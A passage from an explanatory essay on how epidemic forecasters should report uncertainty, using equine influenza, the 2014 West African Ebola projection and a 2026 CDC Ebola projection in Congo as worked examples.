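The intervals for R0 also moved more than they should have. In Kutupalong camp, the estimate fell from 6.4 (interval 4.4 to 8.9) in the first forecast to 2.8 (2.1 to 3.5) on 26 December, and the two intervals do not overlap. Finger and colleagues acknowledge that their model assigned all uncertainty to the parameters and reporting, and suggest that a stochastic model could have represented it better. But adding chance in transmission to the model would not have corrected the error in the reporting delays.

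### Equine influenza in Australia

Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*, tested a stochastic model on the 2007 outbreak of equine influenza in Australia. They treated each property with horses as one case. The method simulates many outbreaks with different parameters, keeps those that resemble the data so far, and continues them into the future. The forecasts therefore account for uncertainty in the parameters and current infections, as well as future process noise. The method does not model reporting errors.

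The forecasts covered four regions at three, five and seven weeks after the first detection. At three weeks, the 95% intervals contained the later course of the outbreak in three regions but not in Sydney. Six of the 12 forecasts predicted too many cases. The largest errors came from forecasts made before the local peak, and in these the actual counts fell well below the intervals.

Theng and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a simple rule, which assumed that daily cases would stay at the last observed number. On average, the model beat this rule for about half a week ahead in Sydney and one week in Tamworth. In the Hunter Valley, the smallest cluster, it beat the rule at almost every horizon up to four weeks, but in the region around Newcastle it did not beat the rule at any future horizon.

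Australian authorities had banned horse movements as soon as they detected the disease, and the model did not represent how the ban would change transmission. Theng and colleagues suggest that the pre-peak forecasts that were far too high may show what would have happened without such controls. That is plausible, but nobody can compare those forecasts with an epidemic in which horses kept moving.

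## How to report the intervals, with two Ebola projections as tests

Two forecasters can publish the same interval for R0 even if one allowed for chance in transmission and the other allowed only for errors in the counts. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone what an interval allows for, so forecasters should state seven things alongside their intervals.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
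|---|---|
| The quantity: R0, this outbreak's growth rate, infections or reported cases | Past chance in transmission belongs in an interval for R0, but not in one for how fast this outbreak grew |
| The sources of noise included and left out | In the running example, ignoring process noise can shrink an interval for R0 from ± 0.06 to ± 0.02 |
| The generation interval: its mean, spread and uncertainty | A growth rate of 0.2 per day and a mean of 5 days fit an R0 of 2.00 or 2.72, depending on the spread |
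| The dates of the data and the type of count | Sierra Leone's growth in 2014 implied an R0 of 2.5 early on and 1.3 later |
| Coverage in simulated epidemics | A nominal 95% interval may contain the true value only half the time |
| Separate intervals for parameters and future counts | An R0 of 1.9 to 2.1 can go with a four-week forecast that spans a factor of three |
| What the forecast holds constant | An interval that assumes constant transmission does not cover a change in behaviour |

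Forecasters often leave out a source of noise because they cannot estimate it. When they do, they should call the interval a lower bound on the uncertainty, as Taylor and colleagues did with their R0 intervals.

This label is especially important when the missing source is large. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives health departments simple methods for projecting outbreaks. One example starts with a single person infected with COVID-19 and projects 4,100 reported cases a day six weeks later, with a 95% interval of 1,500 to 15,100. The interval comes from 10,000 combinations of plausible parameters, but cases grow smoothly in every one.

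The top of that interval is ten times the bottom. The central doubling time is 3.5 days, the same as in the running example, where half of the outbreaks that start from one case die out. Among the outbreaks that continue, chance in transmission alone makes the top of the 95% range almost 150 times the bottom. A health department should therefore treat the width of the published interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

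Labeling an interval a "lower bound" is not a sufficient warning if the missing source of uncertainty shifts the estimate, as a changing reporting probability does. Forecasters should list such possible biases separately and give their direction.

### Rewriting an overconfident sentence

Suppose an analyst of the running example has written:

> R0 is 2.00 (95% interval 1.98–2.02).

The interval comes from a deterministic fit to 10,000 fully reported cases. With chance in transmission included, and a standard error of half a day for the mean generation interval, it widens to about plus or minus 0.2. A better version would be:

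> R0 is about 2.0 (95% interval 1.8–2.2), based on 10,000 cases with first symptoms between 1 and 23 March. This assumes exponentially distributed generation intervals with a mean of 5 days (standard error 0.5). The interval allows for chance in who infects whom, but not for changes in transmission or reporting, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated epidemics, 94% of such intervals contained the true R0.

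The 94% is made up for this example, and a real analyst would have to run the simulations. If the analyst also forecasts cases, that forecast needs its own interval and sentence.

Brouwer and colleagues recommend dating cases by when symptoms began and leaving out the most recent days, whose counts are still incomplete. In one example they drop the last week. The analyst should report any such omission, because it determines which days the estimate describes.

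### Bands that hide the peak

Forecasters usually simulate many epidemics, calculate an interval for each day, and join these intervals into a band. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) show in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that such a band can hide the size of the peak.

Their example is Transmithaca, an imaginary island of a million people. Its forecasters know everything about a virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics have the same shape but different dates. Every simulated epidemic peaks at more than 4,000 cases. But on any given day most of the curves are before or after their peak, so the band for that day lies well below 4,000. The islanders use the band to prepare, and so they plan for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 cases.

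The same thing happened in real projections. Juul and colleagues examined 500 simulated curves of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in Denmark from May to October 2020. If the curves had never crossed, a quarter of the peaks would have been above the 75th percentile for their day. The actual share was 67% in a scenario where Danes stopped social distancing, and 54% and 38% in two more optimistic scenarios.

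The problem is smaller in short forecasts of a growing outbreak. If simulated epidemics grow at the same rate and differ only because of chance events early on, their curves don't cross, and a daily band describes them well. Curves cross when the forecast is long enough for some epidemics to peak before others, or when transmission drifts up in some and down in others.

Juul and colleagues suggest ranking whole curves instead of daily values. In one version, the forecaster draws 50 curves at random, marks the area between the highest and lowest on each day, and gives a point to every curve that stays inside that area throughout. After 100 such draws, the forecaster treats the curves with the most points as the most central and plots the area covered by the top half. Other versions give more weight to the near future or rank curves by the height of their peaks.

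Different rankings produce different bands, and Juul and colleagues say researchers still need to study which works best. They also suggest counting how many simulations contain the event that matters, which is simpler and often more useful to a hospital. If half of the simulations have at least 300 admissions a day for 20 consecutive days, the estimated probability of that event is 50%. In the Danish scenario without distancing, the probability of even one day with 200 admissions was below 50%.

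A forecaster could show a few individual curves, the range of peak sizes and dates, and the probability of running out of beds. None of these can account for noise that the simulations omitted. The Danish curves, for instance, came from a deterministic model with uncertain parameters, so they left out random variation in transmission.

### The 2014 projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected for the CDC, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without more interventions or changes in behaviour. Correcting for under-reporting raised this to 1.4 million.

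Their model was a spreadsheet that followed patients from infection through an incubation period of about 6 days to an infectious period of 6 days. It placed patients in three groups: in hospital, at home with precautions, and at home without effective isolation. Each group had its own daily risk of infecting others. The researchers adjusted these risks, the share of patients in each group and the number of imported cases until they judged by eye that the curve resembled the reported totals.

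This procedure gives no confidence interval, and Meltzer and colleagues did not report one. Their only range was the gap between the uncorrected and corrected figures. They got the correction factor of 2.5 by comparing the model's prediction of hospital beds in use with experts' estimates of the actual number. The correction addresses one part of observation noise, but not process noise or uncertainty about future growth.

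The model predicted cumulative cases well over two weeks. It predicted 2,618 cases in Liberia by 9 September, 9% more than the 2,407 reported, and its total for Sierra Leone on 13 September was 7% too low. The error in Liberia's new cases was probably nearer 30%, because cases there were doubling every 15 to 20 days and roughly two-thirds of the predicted total had already occurred when the 11-day forecast began.

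The error was much larger over five months. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*), so 550,000 was at least 19 times too high as a forecast.

### How much of the miss was noise

A rough calculation shows how far noise could have moved the projection. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August. To reach 550,000 by 20 January, cases had to grow at a rate of 0.037 per day for 142 days. With the spreadsheet's incubation and infectious periods, that growth rate implies an R0 of about 1.5.

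For an outbreak of that size and R0, the SIR formula for curve fits gives the growth rate a standard error of about 0.003 per day from chance in transmission. Weekly reporting errors as large as King and colleagues estimated for Liberia would contribute about 0.006 if the growth rate were estimated from 12 weekly counts. The combined standard error would be about 0.007. Over 142 days, the 95% interval would then run from one-seventh of the forecast to seven times the forecast. Its lower end, about 80,000 cases, is still almost three times the final count for all of West Africa.

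A transmission rate that drifts at random would widen the interval further. With σ = 0.02 per day, drift alone would give a range of 12,000 to 25 million cases, a factor of about 45 on either side of the forecast. This range includes the outcome, but its upper end is more than twice the two countries' combined population.

The main error was to hold transmission constant for five months. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, tested this in one part of Liberia with a stochastic model of contacts among 276,863 people. Their simulations included the treatment beds that the county actually added. They compared three versions:

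- Fitted to June and July only, without behaviour change, half of the 1,000 simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. The county actually reported 623.
- Fitted to June through October, still without behaviour change, the model matched the weekly counts poorly.
- When people became more willing to seek treatment, bury the dead safely and avoid contact, the model matched the counts well.

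Because the model is stochastic, the first version also shows how often the outbreak could have ended early by chance. It ended by 22 November in only 16% of simulations, and the real outbreak was nearly over by then. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The comparison is weakened by the forecast's use of only seven weeks of data and by the extra parameters that helped the version with behaviour change match the counts. On the other hand, Fast and colleagues assumed that patients in treatment units infected nobody, which favoured the new beds as an explanation for the decline.

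Surveys also suggest that people changed their behaviour. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* reports that 65% of people who were exposed to Ebola at funerals and answered the question said they had touched the body, and that this share fell significantly after October 2014. With an R0 of about 1.5, preventing a third of transmission would stop an epidemic's growth.

The CDC gave a similar explanation when it published much lower projections in January 2015. Its *Questions and Answers* (2015) credits new treatment units, home care kits, safe burials and "significant behavioral change". By then, the CDC had also lowered its correction factor for Liberia from 2.5 to 1.5, so under-reporting had not stayed constant either.

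Changes in behaviour may not account for the whole decline. Chowell and colleagues found that local outbreaks often slowed after a few generations of infection. This happened even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. They attribute the slowing to a mixture of behaviour and clustering. More than 70% of transmission could occur within extended families, and the virus soon runs out of new people to infect within a family. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity to the cessation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* examines a related explanation, that some people had much more exposure to the virus than others.

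Noise can therefore explain only a small part of the miss. The rest is harder to divide among behaviour, treatment and clustering because all three slowed transmission in the same months. Meltzer and colleagues had warned that behaviour might change and that projections of three months or less might be more appropriate. They also wrote that their higher figures would become "very unlikely" as countries expanded control measures.

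### The June 2026 projection

Mooring and colleagues published a projection for the CDC on 5 June 2026 that gave probabilities instead of a single number. They used a branching process, which starts with one infected person and randomly draws how many others each case infects. They simulated the outbreak up to 22 August, 90 days after a hypothetical isolation programme began on 24 May.

*Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* lists the prior distributions from which they drew each simulation's parameters. The prior for the mean number of people each case infects had a median of 2.87, with half of its values between 2.60 and 3.16. The model cancels any infection scheduled for after the patient recovers, so the median R0 is only about 2.5. The offspring dispersion k could range from 0.02 to 2.20, which allows for extreme superspreading or very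 little. Generation intervals averaged about 15 days, and about a third of patients died.

The researchers then had to match the simulations to an outbreak of unknown size. By 24 May, Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so they tried assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths by that date. For each assumption, they ran simulations until 500 had reached the assumed number by 24 May, with the first death no later than 24 April.

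They learned almost nothing about R0 from this matching. Its median among the accepted simulations was 2.51, nearly the same as before. With only one death count to match, they couldn't distinguish a fast outbreak that began in late February from a slower one that began in January. The range of R0 in the projection therefore mostly reflects earlier Ebola outbreaks rather than the 2026 data.

ECDC thought an R0 of 2.51 was relatively high and might lead the model to overestimate infections. An earlier outbreak of the same virus in the same area had an estimated R0 of 1.37, with an interval of 0.85 to 2.02.

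From 24 May, the simulated health workers isolated 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients, on average two days after symptoms began. Patients infected nobody once isolated. Immediate isolation would lower an R0 of 2.5 to 2.0, 1.25, 0.75 or 0.13, respectively. The delay makes the reductions slightly smaller. The table shows results for 50 assumed deaths.

| Patients isolated | Chance of 20,000 or more cases | Chance of 4,000 or more deaths |
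|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

With 95% isolation, every simulation stayed below 10,000 cases.

The "one in 20" in the report's summary is the chance of at least 10,000 cases if health workers isolate 70% of patients, assuming 50 deaths. With 200 deaths and the same isolation, the chance was 42%. In the simulations with 50 deaths and 70% isolation, 20% of those with an above-median R0 reached 2,000 deaths, while none of those with a below-median R0 did.

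By the checklist's standards, this projection is much better than the 2014 one. It includes demographic stochasticity, superspreading and uncertain parameters, and it specifies what it holds constant. But it treats each death count as exact and leaves out random drift in transmission and changes in behaviour, so its probabilities understate the uncertainty even within a scenario.

NPR's *CDC report* (2026) opened by saying that the outbreak could result in "upwards of 20,000 cases and 4,000 deaths" within three months. That sentence omits two of the projection's conditions, the 65% probability and the 20% isolation.

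The CDC's own wording was also confusing. In CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), a transcript of its press briefing, the forecasting director Jason Asher said that more than 20,000 cases were projected in "2 out of 3 of our scenarios". He should have said "simulations", because the 65% refers to 500 simulations of one scenario. This sentence would be harder to misquote: "If health workers isolate only one patient in five and nothing else changes, there is about a two-in-three chance of more than 20,000 cases by 22 August."

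### What happened by August and November

By 22 August, the last day of the projection, Congo had confirmed 5,514 cases and 2,642 deaths, and Uganda had confirmed 20 cases, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). WHO counted 5,794 confirmed cases in Congo by 26 August and 11,613 by 17 November (WHO, 2026).

The August count is well below 10,000, but it includes only confirmed cases, whereas the model simulates all cases. That month, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said that health workers were detecting only 30–40% of cases (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*). One reason was that this type of Ebola disease is milder than the better-known Zaire type and easier to confuse with other illnesses. If Boum's figure is right, the true total on 22 August was about 14,000 to 18,000.

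As a rough check, if a third of patients die, as assumed in the model, the 2,642 recorded deaths imply about 8,000 cases, and officials probably missed many deaths. Health workers had traced only about 16% of patients' contacts, and 97% of the deaths in one August week occurred outside Ebola treatment centres. *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that gravediggers in Bunia were burying far more people in November than the official Ebola death records could explain. We therefore can't conclude from the confirmed count that the outbreak stayed below 10,000 cases.

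A total of 14,000 to 18,000 cases would be unsurprising if isolation were poor, since 35% of simulations with 20% isolation and 50 assumed deaths ended below 20,000. With 70% isolation, only about 5% of simulations ended between 10,000 and 20,000. The CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, had said in June that the real isolation level appeared to be at the lower end of the scenarios, but nobody knew the percentage.

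The outcome also fits other explanations. R0 may have been lower than 2.5, as ECDC suspected, or people may have avoided infection without any isolation programme. More deaths in May would have the opposite effect, leading to more cases, because the outbreak would already have been further along. The total number of cases on one date can't distinguish between these possibilities, just as the number of deaths on one date could not determine R0.

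After August, confirmed case counts stopped growing exponentially. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives 10,668 cases by 3 November. New cases averaged about 71 a day between 26 August and that date, and about 68 a day over the next two weeks. Steady counts suggest a reproduction number near 1, but they could also mean that laboratories had reached their testing capacity.

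If the simulations with 20% isolation had continued to November, simulated cases would have kept doubling roughly every two weeks. The simulated total would have become dozens of times larger between 22 August and 17 November, while the confirmed total only doubled. Mooring and colleagues had warned that their model could produce unrealistically large outbreaks over longer periods.

### Scoring a scenario

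A scenario, unlike a forecast, describes what would happen under stated conditions, so researchers can't score it against the outcome unless they know whether those conditions held. The CDC's four isolation levels could not all occur, and the report did not say how likely each one was. The report's 65% is therefore not the CDC's probability that the outbreak would exceed 20,000 cases.

The same applies to the 550,000 cases projected in 2014, since countries did expand their control measures. Chowell and colleagues argue that any early projection more than a few weeks ahead should count as a scenario, because nobody can fully predict interventions and behaviour.

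Researchers can still test several parts of a scenario projection:

- They can compare its inputs with later estimates. The CDC's model gave a 95% range of 19.5% to 48.1% for the share of patients who die. The crude share among confirmed cases was 48.1% in late August, though this is probably too high if health workers miss mild cases.
- They can check its first few weeks, before conditions have had much time to change.
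- They can rerun it with the conditions that actually occurred. For the 2026 projection, this would require a measurement of how many patients entered isolation and how soon.

The last test works only if the measurement comes from outside the case counts. Brouwer and colleagues' median projection for Michigan four weeks after 5 April 2021 was 14,200 reported COVID-19 cases a day if nothing changed, or 7,400 if transmission fell by 25%. Actual case counts were lower than in either scenario, and the researchers later found that a 45% fall in transmission matched the data.

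That is a useful estimate of how much transmission changed, but it doesn't test the model, because a researcher who can choose any reduction after seeing the outcome will nearly always find one that fits. Brouwer and colleagues are right that a deviation from the projection does not mean the model was wrong, but it doesn't mean the model was right either. Forecasters could make their scenarios easier to test by saying in advance which measurement will show which scenario occurred.

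They could also publish a forecast alongside the scenarios, with a probability for each isolation level and a date for checking the result. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* notes that researchers seldom check the accuracy of forecasts made during an outbreak, even afterwards.

### Whether wide intervals discourage action

One objection to wide intervals is that officials may use them as a reason to wait. Paula Park reported on the debate for the science news site SciDev.Net in 2015, after King and colleagues published their paper on modelling errors. Ben Bolker of McMaster University worried that if modellers had expressed great uncertainty about Ebola, officials might have decided they didn't know enough to act. He still preferred forecasts with reliable statements of uncertainty. Aaron King argued that attention to uncertainty helps people prepare rationally for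 a range of likely scenarios.

The 2014 projections give Bolker's worry some support. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably prompted the strong international response. If so, a forecast that was far too high may have saved lives.

But the case for acting quickly did not depend on the projection of 550,000 cases. Meltzer and colleagues also simulated gradually raising the share of patients in treatment units to 70%. If the increase began on 23 September, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 cases a day. A one-month delay raised the peak to 4,178, and with a two-month delay there were 10,184 cases a day by 20 January. The exact numbers are uncertain, but delay leads to many more cases in any epidemic that is growing exponentially.

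A wider interval can strengthen the case for preparation. Suppose a forecaster expects 5,000 cases next month and hospitals can treat 10,000. If the 95% interval runs from the forecast divided by 1.5 to the forecast multiplied by 1.5, the chance of exceeding capacity is about 0.04%, assuming errors are normal on a log scale. If the correct factor is 3.5, the chance is 14%. An official who saw only the narrow interval would have no reason to prepare more beds.

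False precision also does harm after a forecast fails. Brouwer and colleagues say that overconfident predictions reduce trust in models, and cite the overestimates of the West African epidemic as an example. They don't measure this loss of trust, and nobody has measured how much the alarming figures helped. An exaggerated forecast may bring help to one outbreak and make officials doubt warnings about the next.

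Much of the difficulty with a wide interval comes from how forecasters present it. In the running example, 100 infectious people become about 27,000 after four weeks, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,000 to 95,000 if transmission doesn't change. If the country has 500 treatment beds, even the lower end is about 16 times the number of beds, so the decision to add beds is the same throughout the interval. An official who sees only the range might dismiss it as guesswork.

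Sometimes the best decision depends on where in the interval the true value lies. If the reproduction number could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3, the outbreak may already be shrinking, and a ministry might reasonably wait for another week of data before closing markets. It could still hire contact tracers at once, because they cost less and would help narrow the interval.
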